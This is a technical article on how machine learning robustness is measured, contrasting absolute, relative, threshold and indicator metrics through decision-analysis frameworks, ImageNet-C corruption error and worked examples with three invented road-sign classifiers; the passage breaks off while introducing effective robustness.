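# Absolute, Relative, Threshold and Indicator Measures of Machine Learning Robustness

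## What a robustness metric measures

Robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or its surroundings change. A model is a program that has learned a task from examples, such as naming the road sign in a photograph. Developers usually test it on other photographs from the same source as the examples, and the result is called its clean performance. This can overstate how well the model will perform in use, where lenses get dirty, fog obscures signs and people sometimes tamper with them. A robustness metric is a rule that turns a model's performance under a set of such conditions into one figure. Metrics differ in whether they assess a model alone or compare it with something else, and in whether they give the level of performance or only whether that level is good enough. They can disagree about which of several models is the most robust.

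Often nobody calculates a robustness metric at all. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 50 large medical models in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* and found no robustness assessment for about 31% of them. For another third, the evidence was consistent performance across several datasets. They consider this a convenient proxy that doesn't guarantee robustness, because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown.

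### A model, a performance measure and a set of conditions

Calculating a robustness metric requires the options under comparison, a measure of how well an option performs, and the future conditions that might occur. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes these inputs for planners choosing between water supply schemes or flood defences. In machine learning, the options are models. If f(x, s) is the performance of model x under condition s, testing x under n conditions gives n numbers, f(x, s₁) to f(x, sₙ). The metric converts these numbers into a single value, R(x, S), where S is the set of conditions.

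All three involve a choice. For example, the thing under test can include more than the model. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that failures can also arise in the data pipelines and other software around the model, so a good score for the model may be weak evidence that the product is robust.

Classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, are usually judged by accuracy, the share of inputs they get right, but another measure sometimes suits the task better. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) compares a video filter for children with a detector of shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks some good videos. The shop may care more about recall, the share of thieves the detector catches, and accept false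 alarms. If harmful videos are rare, the filter could let many more of them through when footage is poor and still keep its accuracy, so a robustness metric based on accuracy would miss the problem.

Conditions have to be exact enough for someone else to repeat the test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark made from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photographs are altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. This makes 75 conditions, five of which are fog, so identifying a condition requires both the type of alteration and its severity. Even randomly generated disturbances depend on human choice, because they come from a range that a person has defined (*White Paper Machine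 Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021).

Three invented road-sign classifiers, A, B and C, illustrate the problem of comparison. They have the following accuracy, in percent, under five conditions.

| Model (invented) | Clean | Noise | Blur | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90 | 88 | 74 | 52 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| C | 76 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 70 |

No model leads in every column. A leads in four but comes last at night, 14 points behind B and 18 behind C. C leads at night but trails A by 20 points on clean images. B leads in no column. To rank the models from these fifteen numbers, somebody has to decide how much a gain in one column is worth against a loss in another.

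One way to avoid that decision is to compare models in pairs and count how many columns each wins. Here this vote gives a clear ranking, since A beats B and C by four columns to one, and B beats C by three to two. But a vote ignores the size of the gaps, so A's collapse at night counts for no more than its three-point lead over C in fog. Votes can also form a cycle, in which every model loses to another. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on 57 exam subjects, using measures such as accuracy, response time and output length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of those three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The paper found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Its voters were performance measures rather than conditions, but cycles can occur whenever three or more columns rank three or more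 models.

Giving every model a single number prevents circular rankings, but the resulting order may still be a poor one. Gordienko and colleagues ranked models by their average place across the measures and found 44 subjects in which adding one more model could reverse the order of two others near the top. Averaging the scores themselves avoids these reversals, though a few extreme results can dominate the average.

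### Robustness of what, and to what

A common first definition is that a model is robust when small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. Tamponi and colleagues think this is a fair intuition but useless in practice, because it doesn't specify which changes, which output, or how small the changes must be. They instead ask "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?"

Behind their questions lies an analysis by Freiesleben and Grote that divides robustness into four parts. The target is whatever ought to stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the images it receives. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the largest movement of the target that anyone will accept. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with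 T for the target in its initial state, T(m) for the target after change m, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

d(T, T(m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is the distance between the two values. The tolerance depends on the job. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, who take over this analysis, expect a much smaller one for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

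If the target is accuracy, the domain is noise and blur, and the tolerance is ten points, then model A is robust because its accuracy falls by at most 8 points from the clean figure. Model C is also robust, with a fall of at most 5 points. Model B is not, because blur lowers its accuracy by 12 points. If the domain also includes night, model A fails too, by a wide margin. A model fails if its accuracy falls by more than the tolerance under any one condition in the domain, however rare that condition may be in practice.

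It seems odd that C passes, because it gets about a quarter of clean images wrong. It passes mainly because it has little accuracy to lose. Ben Braiek and Khomh address this by treating good performance on ordinary data as a precondition, so that the robustness of a model without it is of little concern. Another solution is to limit something other than the change in accuracy. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for an "acceptance criterion", which can be either a maximum change or a minimum accuracy. With a minimum of 75% under noise and blur, A and B pass and C fails. Depending on the criterion, C can therefore pass and B fail, or the reverse, on the same results under the same two conditions, and neither verdict is mistaken.

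Calling a model robust without saying what it is robust to causes confusion. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) read 274 publications for *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found the word used in eight senses. The most frequent, at 27% of the cases examined, was robustness to disturbed inputs. Others included robustness to missing data, wrong labels in the training examples, patients from another hospital, and deliberate attacks. A model could do well on any of these and badly on the rest, which is why Owotogbe and colleagues insist that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to every other kind.

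### Natural changes, adversarial changes and distribution shift

The main division among input changes is between natural changes, which nobody intends to make the model fail, and adversarial changes, which are deliberate attempts to mislead it. Ben Braiek and Khomh give an example of each. If traffic signs were photographed in a region where it rarely snows, the same signs under heavy snow are a natural change. An adversarial change is noise, too faint for a person to see, that an attacker adds to a medical image so that the model labels a mole as a malignant tumour. Researchers therefore distinguish natural (or non-adversarial) robustness from adversarial robustness.

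Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to common corruptions as the average result over the corruptions, and adversarial robustness as the worst result an attacker can produce within a perturbation budget. The budget, usually written ε, is the largest change to an input that the test allows. An attacker also tailors the change to the model, so in the invented table the fog column could use the same foggy photographs for A, B and C, but an "attack" column would use different images for each. The border between the two kinds is blurred, however. Xian and colleagues note that careless cropping of an image, or an accidental deletion in a text, can make a model fail much as an attack would.

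Distribution shift, the broader term, means any difference between the mix of inputs a model learned from and the mix it is given later. Both snow and attacks can produce one, but it can also happen when nothing is wrong with any single image. Some years after ImageNet appeared, researchers imitated the original procedure to collect new test photographs, called ImageNetV2. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 standard models on both sets. Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on the two sets.

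Taori and colleagues use "natural" more narrowly than most, only for shifts in which the images are unmodified, so they call fog that a program adds to a photograph "synthetic". *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) uses a wider and more convenient category, in which a change is non-adversarial if nobody means harm by it, whether weather or software made the fog. The narrow distinction still matters for evidence because, across 204 models and 213 test settings, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to computer-made changes often carried over little or not at all to shifts in real photographs.

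### How much is known about the inputs

Input uncertainty means not knowing which conditions a model will be used in, or how often each will occur. In the mildest case, the frequencies are known. For example, a road authority with good weather records might know what share of its camera images will show fog. Robustness can then be defined as an expected value, which is the sum of the model's performance under each condition weighted by that condition's frequency. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) uses a definition of this form, with an integral instead of a sum because disturbances can vary continuously.

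Which classifier is best can depend on how often each kind of image occurs, even when the table and the rule stay the same. Suppose the three invented classifiers will see only clean daytime images and night images. A has the highest expected accuracy if night images make up less than 30% of the total, B if they make up between 30% and about 78%, and C if they make up more than that.

Developers often have a sensible list of conditions but don't know how often each will occur, perhaps because the customer has not yet decided where to install the cameras. McPhail and colleagues use the term deep uncertainty for cases where people can list several plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood, because they lack knowledge or because the parties to the decision disagree. Benchmarks can easily run into the same problem. In ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich include the real-world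 frequency of each corruption in their definition of robustness, but their summary score gives all 15 types equal weight, which amounts to assuming that frost on the lens is as common as a compressed file. The frequency of attacks is even harder to estimate, because an attacker who finds that a trick works will use it more, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

In the worst case, the list of test conditions is itself incomplete. Writers on planning also use the term deep uncertainty for this situation, in which people know only that something they have not thought of may happen. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that developers usually cannot anticipate natural shifts, so they invent distortions to test on as a proxy. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because they want to learn how a model copes with corruptions it has never seen. They cite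 earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a model for other blurs. Given that result and the weak transfer that Taori and colleagues measured, a good score on the listed conditions provides rather little evidence about performance under other conditions.

Xian and colleagues propose to narrow the gap by writing a robustness specification for each task. Their specification for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four leading vendors, common imaging artefacts, and typing errors in the instructions. Such a list is better than an arbitrary one, but it can only cover conditions its writers expect.

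A buyer who cares about average accuracy could quickly work out which of A, B and C is the most robust, given reliable frequencies for all five conditions. The buyer can't do this without knowing how much of the driving will happen at night, and the comparison is even harder if the buyer suspects that the table should also include snow, glare or stickers on the signs.

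## The two distinctions and where they come from

Water planners have to choose between reservoirs, pipelines and desalination plants that will run for decades, without knowing how much rain will fall. Decision theorists and planners have proposed many formulas for picking a robust option, and these often lead to different choices. McPhail and colleagues analyzed eleven of the formulas and found that each reduces a table of results to one number in the same three steps: transforming the values, selecting some of them, and combining the selected values. The distinctions between absolute and relative measures and between threshold and indicator measures both concern only the first step.

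### Transform, select, combine

The transformation works on each performance value f(x, s) separately. In the simplest case it changes nothing, and 88% accuracy under blur stays 88. Another option is to replace each value with its regret, which is the gap between the model and the best available model for that condition. In the invented table, A gets 74% in fog and B gets 68%, so B's regret in fog is 6 points. A planner who only wants to know whether an option is good enough can instead replace each value with a pass or a fail. Writing f′ for the transformed value, the three options are:

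- unchanged: f′(x, s) = f(x, s)
- regret: f′(x, s) = max f(y, s) − f(x, s), where the maximum is over all the models y under comparison, including x
- pass or fail: f′(x, s) = 1 if f(x, s) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, where τ is the required performance

The next step is to select which transformed values to use. Some metrics use them all, while others use only the worst, the best, or a few points in between. This choice largely determines how risk-averse a metric is. McPhail and colleagues rate the risk aversion of their eleven metrics from one to five stars, though they admit that the ratings are subjective. A metric that uses only the worst condition gets five stars, one that uses only the best gets one, and a plain average gets three. They suggest more caution where failure would do more harm, so a planner should consider worse conditions for a city's water supply than for restoring a stream.

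If the selection leaves a single value, that value is the result. Otherwise the metric combines the values, usually by taking their mean or sum. Some metrics also account for the spread of the values. Unusually good results raise the variance just as unusually bad ones do, so a model's score on a metric that rewards a high mean and a low variance can fall when the model improves. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compared five metrics on a policy for the European energy system, favours reporting the mean and the spread separately. Planners then have twice as many objectives to weigh, but they can see how much average performance they would give up for more consistency.

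The choice between a worst-case and an average metric is therefore separate from both distinctions. In the invented table, the mean accuracy over the four altered conditions (noise, blur, fog and night) is 76 for A, 73 for B and 71 for C. The worst accuracy is 52 for A, 66 for B and 70 for C. These two metrics rank the models in opposite orders, yet both are absolute, because they use only the model's own accuracy, and both are indicators, because they have no pass mark.

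The three steps are independent enough that programmers can replace one without changing the others. The software package rapid.robustness, which is based on this framework, lets users build a new metric by supplying one function for each step. Its documentation has only a "TODO" in place of guidance on choosing these functions.

### The four cells

McPhail and colleagues classify the transformations by whether the metric uses an option's own performance or its performance relative to another option or a benchmark, and by whether it gives the actual level of performance or only whether that level is satisfactory. These two distinctions form a table with four cells, in which brackets mark the methods they left out of their analysis.

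| | Absolute performance | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual level of performance** | mean (Laplace's principle of insufficient reason); worst case (maximin); best case (maximax); Hurwicz's weighting of worst and best; mean-variance; skewness; peakedness | minimax regret; 90th percentile minimax regret; undesirable deviations |
| **Whether performance is satisfactory** | Starr's domain criterion; (info-gap) | (management option rank equivalence, or MORE); (Pareto optimal MORE); (decision scaling) |

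"Indicator measure" and "threshold measure" are short names for the two rows. Planners more often call the threshold measures "satisficing metrics".

The absolute indicators include most of the classic rules of decision theory. Laplace's principle is to treat every condition as equally likely when nothing is known about the probabilities, which amounts to taking the mean. The maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950, picks the option whose worst result is highest. Maximax, the optimistic version, picks the option whose best result is highest. In 1953 Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and best results, with the weight on the worst chosen by the user. If the worst and best altered conditions count equally, B scores 73 and the other two score 71, so each of the three classifiers wins under one of the classic rules. The other metrics in this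 cell are much newer and concern the shape of the results. Skewness favours options whose results lean towards the good end, and peakedness favours options whose results cluster around the middle.

Relative indicators began with regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. His minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A planner who uses it wants to avoid finding out later that another choice would have been far better. The 90th percentile version ignores the most extreme regrets, so a single unusual condition can't determine the choice.

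Undesirable deviations, the third metric in this cell, uses a different reference point, the median of an option's own results. It adds up the shortfalls from that median in the worse half of the conditions. The totals are 36 for classifier A, 12 for B and 1 for C, and no classifier's total depends on the other two. C does best because its results hardly vary. The metric is relative only in that it measures distance from a baseline, and a model that was equally bad everywhere would get a perfect score of zero.

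The threshold measures build on an observation that Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, made in 1956. He noted that people often look for an option that meets their requirements rather than the best possible one, which he called satisficing. Starr's domain criterion, from 1963, turns this idea into a measurement by giving the share of all plausible futures in which an option meets the required performance. Planners can test only a finite number of futures, so they usually simplify the criterion to the fraction of tested scenarios that the option passes. The machine learning equivalent is the pass fraction. Info-gap theory also sets a required performance, but it measures how far conditions can move from an expected future before the option fails to meet it.

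McPhail and colleagues classify the domain criterion as absolute, although they describe it as measuring robustness "relative to a threshold". The criterion compares an option's own performance with the threshold, so the result does not depend on which other options are available.

### Why the relative threshold cell is in brackets

The three methods in the relative threshold cell find crossover points, where one option stops being better than another. The previous section gave two for the classifiers, the shares of night images at which first B and then C becomes the best choice. Someone who knows roughly how much night driving to expect can use these figures to choose a model.

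However, the crossover points do not give A, B or C a robustness score. McPhail and colleagues left these methods out because their framework compares robustness values, and these methods produce none. They don't argue that combining a relative value with a pass mark is impossible or useless. Counting the conditions in which a model does at least as well as a chosen rival gives a simple metric for this cell. A town that already uses B, for example, might want to know in what share of conditions a replacement would be no worse.

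One project can need measures from different cells. A city's water supply has to meet demand, and for that McPhail and colleagues recommend a threshold measure such as the domain criterion. The city may also want the cheapest scheme that meets demand, which requires an indicator of cost. If it mainly worries about paying for expensive infrastructure that it turns out not to need, they suggest regret in cost.

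### One metric from each cell

The following table shows one metric from each cell for the classifiers, under the four altered conditions only. The required accuracy for the pass fraction is 70%.

| Metric | Kind | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | absolute indicator | 76 | 73 | 71 | A |
| Pass fraction | absolute threshold | 3/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | C |
| Largest regret | relative indicator | 18 | 10 | 18 | B |
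| Share of conditions at least as good as B | relative threshold | 3/4 | (reference) | 2/4 | A |

A has the highest mean because its strong results under noise and blur outweigh its poor result at night. C has the highest pass fraction because it passes in every condition, while A fails at night and B fails both at night and in fog. But C passes narrowly, with results between 70% and 72%, and its lead depends on rapid.robustness counting a result exactly at the threshold as a pass, which it does unless the user changes a setting. If models had to exceed 70% rather than reach it, C would fail at night and tie with A.

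To calculate regret, one needs the best accuracy in each column, which is 90 for noise, 88 for blur, 74 for fog and 70 for night. Subtracting each model's accuracy gives these regrets:

| Model | Noise | Blur | Fog | Night | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

B ranks first, although it is not the best model in any column, because it is never very far behind the best. A and C tie. A's largest regret comes at night, where its accuracy is also lowest, but C's comes under noise, where its accuracy is higher than in any other altered condition. A model's worst condition for regret can therefore differ from its worst condition for accuracy, so "worst-case robustness" is ambiguous unless the writer states which is meant.

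The last row counts the conditions in which a model matches or beats B. A does so under noise, blur and fog, and C does so in fog and at night. Like the vote between pairs of models in the previous section, this count doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. B would get 4/4 because it always matches itself, so the row can only rank A and C.

The two distinctions do not fully explain why A, C and B each win one of the first three rows. The regret row takes the worst value, whereas the first two rows average over all four conditions, so the selection changes along with the transformation. If only the worst value counts, switching from accuracy to regret changes the winner from C to B. Averaged over all conditions, regret is 4.5 for A, 7.5 for B and 9.5 for C, which ranks them in the same order as mean accuracy.

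This isn't a coincidence. The best available accuracy averages 80.5 over the four columns, and this figure is the same for every model. A model's mean regret is 80.5 minus its mean accuracy, so the model with the highest mean accuracy always has the lowest mean regret. More generally:

mean regret of x = (mean of the best available performance) − (mean performance of x)

Buyers who average over all the conditions with fixed weights therefore don't need to choose between performance and regret to rank the options. The choice matters if they use the worst case or a percentile. The threshold distinction matters even for an average, because replacing accuracy with pass or fail moves first place from A to C.

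### Other ways to classify robustness metrics

Engineers who design physical products have classified robustness metrics by the information each one requires. In a paper also titled *Robustness Metrics*, Göhler, Eifler and Howard (2016) reviewed 108 publications and found 38 metrics that differ in more than detail. They sorted these into four classes, all of which require a model of the product or an experiment on it. The classes differ in whether they also require limits on acceptable performance, and whether they require information about how much the inputs will vary.

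| Class | What the metric gives | Needs limits? | Needs expected variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | how strongly the output reacts to a change in an input | no | no |
| Size of feasible design space | how far inputs can vary before the output breaks a limit | yes | no |
| Expectancy and dispersion | the average output and its spread | no | yes |
| Probability of compliance | the chance that the output stays within its limits | yes | yes |

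Their example is a car's accelerator pedal, based on the part involved in Toyota's recall of several million cars in 2009 and 2010, but with made-up dimensions and limits. A spring has to push the pedal back when the driver lets go. The turning force that does this must be above zero, or the throttle sticks, and below 500 newton-millimetres, or the pedal is too hard to hold down. If one of the pedal's dimensions, nominally 6 mm, changes by 5%, the turning force changes by about 13%, or 2.6 times as much. This ratio is a sensitivity metric, and the engineer can't tell from it whether the pedal will work.

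The metrics that use limits are closer to an answer. If nothing else varies, the 6 mm dimension can range from 4.375 to 8.55 mm, so the nearest limit is 1.625 mm away. Since the factory expects to keep it within 0.035 mm, this dimension alone looks very safe. But the other dimensions, the friction and the stiffness of the spring vary too. With all of them included, the turning force has a variance of 98,434, or a standard deviation of about 314 newton-millimetres. Göhler, Eifler and Howard remark that such a figure is hard to interpret without the limits. With the limits, the probability that the force is acceptable is only 71%. It drops to 68% if another part of the pedal must also withstand the load on it.

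A developer could use metrics from all four classes to evaluate a road-sign classifier. They could measure how many points of accuracy the model loses for each step of fog severity, the thickest fog in which it still reaches 70% accuracy, the mean and spread of its accuracy over a typical year, or the probability that its accuracy on a given day is at least 70%.

The column for limits makes the same distinction as the one between threshold and indicator measures. The column for expected variation has no counterpart in the planners' table because it concerns how much is known about the inputs. No column covers relative measures. Engineers can use the metrics to compare two designs, but they calculate each design's figure separately. Göhler, Eifler and Howard also left out metrics that only take the average, maximum or minimum of other metrics. The last two steps of the planners' framework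 cover those operations.

Some engineers object to measuring robustness at all. *A Decision-based Perspective on Assessing System Robustness* criticises metrics based on the standard deviation of a system's responses, or on the ratio of disturbed to normal performance, as inconsistent with the theory of rational choice. It argues that a metric is useful only if it helps someone decide on a design, and that a proper analysis of the decision makes a separate robustness figure unnecessary. This is convincing where the probabilities are known, because the expected value then already includes the harm from bad conditions. It is less convincing where nobody can supply the probabilities, and planners developed many of their metrics for that situation.

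### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) classifies methods for evaluating neural networks as statistical, formal or empirical, based on the type of evidence they produce. With statistical methods, an evaluator measures performance on test data and checks whether it reaches a target. With formal methods, the evaluator proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some domain, for instance that the system always stays within its safety bounds. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, so another evaluator may not be able to reproduce the result.

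These categories are independent of those in the planners' table. Suppose a town requires a classifier to read 70% of signs correctly in fog. A laboratory could test this on thousands of foggy photographs, and the town could also send out a car with an expert on board. Both tests would use an absolute threshold, but they would provide different evidence that the model meets it. A formal proof would give stronger assurance than either, though only for the inputs it covers. It might also establish stability instead of good performance. Stability means that the output changes little when the input does, so a classifier that labels every sign "stop" is perfectly stable even though it misreads all other signs. The 2021 ISO/IEC report distinguishes stability from robustness and notes that a stable system need not be robust.

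Thresholds are central to the statistical methods. The 2021 report defines a robustness property by one or more thresholds that performance on the test data must meet. One of its methods tests a model on ordinary data and again on changed data, and counts the model as robust if its performance drops by a small enough amount. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods, would require evaluators to fix the threshold before the test, whether they measure the drop in performance, the share of test cases that fail, or the estimated probability that a robustness property is violated. Each of these measures is an indicator to which the evaluator would add a threshold.

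The draft makes an exception for two other types of metric. One estimates a lower bound on the smallest input change that would alter a model's decision, and the other measures how sharply the surface formed by the model's outputs curves. ISO/IEC advises using such figures to compare models and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". This advice differs from the planners' distinction because it concerns how to use the result. By the planners' test both metrics are absolute, since an evaluator can calculate either from a single model. The 2021 report also distinguishes absolute from relative maximum error, where "relative" means the error is given as a percentage of the range over which the system operates.

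### Carrying the scheme over to machine learning

Most classifications of robustness in machine learning use other distinctions. Tamponi and colleagues sort robustness by what should stay stable and which changes it should withstand, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* separates local from global robustness and known from unknown conditions. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, organise the research by the stage of development at which a method applies, by the type of model and task, and by how researchers assess robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh use the word "indicator" differently, applying it to reproducibility and explainability, which they treat as signs that a model is robust. None of these works uses the planners' scheme, which comes from decision analysis and sorts metrics into absolute or relative, and threshold or indicator.

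Most of this carries over easily to machine learning, with models in place of water schemes, test conditions in place of future scenarios, and the same arithmetic. Attacks are harder to fit in, because each model faces its own altered images, whereas all the schemes in a planning study face the same drought. Regret under attack therefore makes sense only if the condition is the attacker's perturbation budget and each model faces the strongest known attack against it within that budget. If the attack on model A is stronger than the attack on model B for its budget, part of the difference in regret comes from the attacks rather than the models.

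## Absolute and relative measures

An absolute measure uses nothing except the results of the model under test. Model A's mean accuracy over the four altered conditions is 76% whether it has two rivals or two hundred. A relative measure compares the model's performance with a reference point, usually by subtraction or division:

f′(x, s) = f(x, s) − r or f′(x, s) = f(x, s) / r,

where r is the reference value. The metric then selects and combines the transformed values as usual.

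The main reason to compare models is that some conditions are harder than others. C's 72% under noise is a much weaker result than A's 74% in fog, although the scores are close, because A gets 90% under noise and no model in the table does better than A in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich scale their ImageNet-C results to account for such differences in difficulty, since fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does.

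Comparing every result with the same constant adds no information. For example, subtracting accuracy from 100 gives the error rate. A useful reference value has to vary between conditions or between models. Subtracting a value that varies only between conditions, such as the best available accuracy, doesn't change the order of the models' averages, but a reference value that varies between models can change it, even with a plain average.

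Machine learning researchers use four main reference points, which differ in how many other models someone has to test.

| Reference point | Typical metric | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own clean performance | robustness score | none |
| A fixed reference model | mean corruption error | one |
| The trend across many models | effective robustness | often dozens |
| The best available model | regret | every rival |

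### The model's own clean performance

The simplest relative measure is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps when the inputs change. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, call this the robustness score:

R = A(altered) / A(clean)

Their standard image classifier got 83% of clean images right. It scored 0.81 under one kind of noise and 0.61 under one kind of blur, so its accuracy was about 67% and 51%. They add up the scores for a set of alterations, whereas Ben Braiek and Khomh average them, which makes test sets of different sizes easier to compare. The average scores are 0.79 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.93 for C, the reverse of their order by mean accuracy.

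Many benchmarks report the drop from clean accuracy as a difference rather than a ratio. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of alteration and severity. One of its metrics is the largest drop from a model's clean accuracy. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this was 5.6 points for Molmo2-8B and 9.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B. Molmo2-8B is more robust by this metric, but it answered only 31.2% of the questions correctly with clean images, less than the 32.4% that InternVL3.5-14B answered correctly under its worst alteration. The difference is only about six questions out of 532, but it gives a buyer no reason to prefer Molmo2-8B for its smaller drop.

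Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or errors. A model that falls from 99% to 97% keeps 98% of its accuracy but makes three times as many errors. Another that falls from 80% to 72% keeps 90% of its accuracy and makes 1.4 times as many errors. The first model is more robust by the ratio of accuracies but less robust by the ratio of errors.

### Is a drop from the clean score relative?

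The robustness score is arguably absolute, because it compares a model's results with the model's own clean error and doesn't change when other models are introduced. It therefore meets the requirement that Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) set in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, where they want a score that is intrinsic to the model and does not depend on a chosen reference.

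Yet the same paper calls such a comparison "relative robustness" and distinguishes it from absolute error. McPhail and colleagues also class the undesirable deviations metric as relative, although it measures distance from an option's own median. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness itself as "relative stability". By their definition, a model's accuracy in fog measures robustness only when compared with its accuracy in clear weather.

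One good way to classify a measure is to ask what a buyer could conclude from the score alone. A buyer cannot tell from C's 0.93 that C misreads 29% of signs in the altered conditions, or that A and B both have higher mean accuracy there. A model that reads 10% of signs correctly in every condition, including clean images, scores a perfect 1, and so does a model that reads 95% correctly throughout. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) warn in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* that even an untrained network that answers at random scores 1, and they compare scores only between models with similar clean accuracy.

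The score can also fall when a model improves. If A's clean accuracy rose from 96% to 98% and nothing else changed, its robustness score would drop from 0.79 to 0.78, even though no user would be worse off.

A drop from the clean score is a relative measure, because readers cannot tell from it how well the model performs without also knowing the clean score. It differs from the other relative measures in that its reference value comes from the same model, so competing models' results do not affect it.

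The practical remedy is to publish the drop with the accuracy or error it was calculated from. Windmann and colleagues do this for models that forecast air quality, wind power, transformer readings and traffic from sensor data. They simulate eight sensor faults, such as noise, drift and missing readings, and report each model's clean error, its error under the worst fault, and its worst degradation from clean error. Some models with low clean errors degraded sharply, and ranking by clean error could give a different order from ranking by error under the worst fault.

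Saxena and colleagues propose another remedy, dividing the drop by the benefit the model gets from seeing the image. They measure that benefit by also testing the model on the question alone. A result of 100% means the altered image is no more useful than no image. A model that guesses at random can't earn a perfect score, because it gets no benefit from images and the calculation would divide by zero. However, the metric becomes erratic when the benefit is small. On the difficult questions, images added only 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, and its average result was −6.8%, meaning it did slightly better with altered images than with clean ones.

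### A fixed reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each type of corruption c, they add up the model's error rates E at the five levels of severity s and divide by AlexNet's total:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruption types. Researchers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

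A second version measures how much worse the model gets. It subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

The average of these is the relative mCE. The names are misleading because mCE is also a relative measure. The difference is that relative mCE has two reference points, AlexNet and the model's own clean performance.

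Progress looked very different under the two versions. AlexNet had a clean error of 43.5%, and the later ResNet-50 had one of 23.9%. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. Its relative mCE was 105.0, meaning corruption increased its error rate slightly more than it increased AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate in general but hardly any more robust.

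The same thing happens to the invented classifiers if B is the reference model and there is only one level of severity:

| Metric (lower is better) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corruption error | 82 | 100 | 113 |
| Relative mean corruption error | 102.5 | 100 | 32 |

A makes fewer errors than B overall but loses slightly more accuracy when conditions change. C makes the most errors and loses the least.

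The choice of baseline can affect which model wins, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even one that is always wrong. Any baseline puts the scores on a common scale, but dividing by its errors gives more weight to the conditions in which it makes few errors. With a baseline that is always wrong, the mCE is the average error, which is 24% for A, 27% for B and 29% for C. If the baseline is instead a classifier designed for night driving, with 20% error at night and 50% under noise, blur and fog, night counts two and a half times as much as each of the other conditions. The scores become 84 for A, 79.5 for B and 80.5 for C, so B wins instead of A.

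Even AlexNet was not a perfectly fixed reference. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers processed the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and it takes its AlexNet error rates from another paper. It also reports the plain average error, which does not depend on AlexNet but is still affected by the differences in processing. Later summaries can get the formula wrong. Ben Braiek and Khomh, for example, add up a separate ratio for every corruption and severity without averaging, which would give AlexNet a score of 75 instead of 1.

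Some recent benchmarks keep the mCE formula but no longer use AlexNet as the baseline. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves the baseline model unspecified, which lets users choose one that suits their field. Saxena and colleagues use whichever tested model has the lowest clean accuracy, so adding a model with even lower clean accuracy would change every model's score. They also found that the mCE ranked the models differently from their own metric, which is based on the benefit of seeing the image.

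### The trend across many models

A more accurate model usually does better on unfamiliar images too. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate this advantage from robustness, and they illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on new images, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 percentage points instead of 14.

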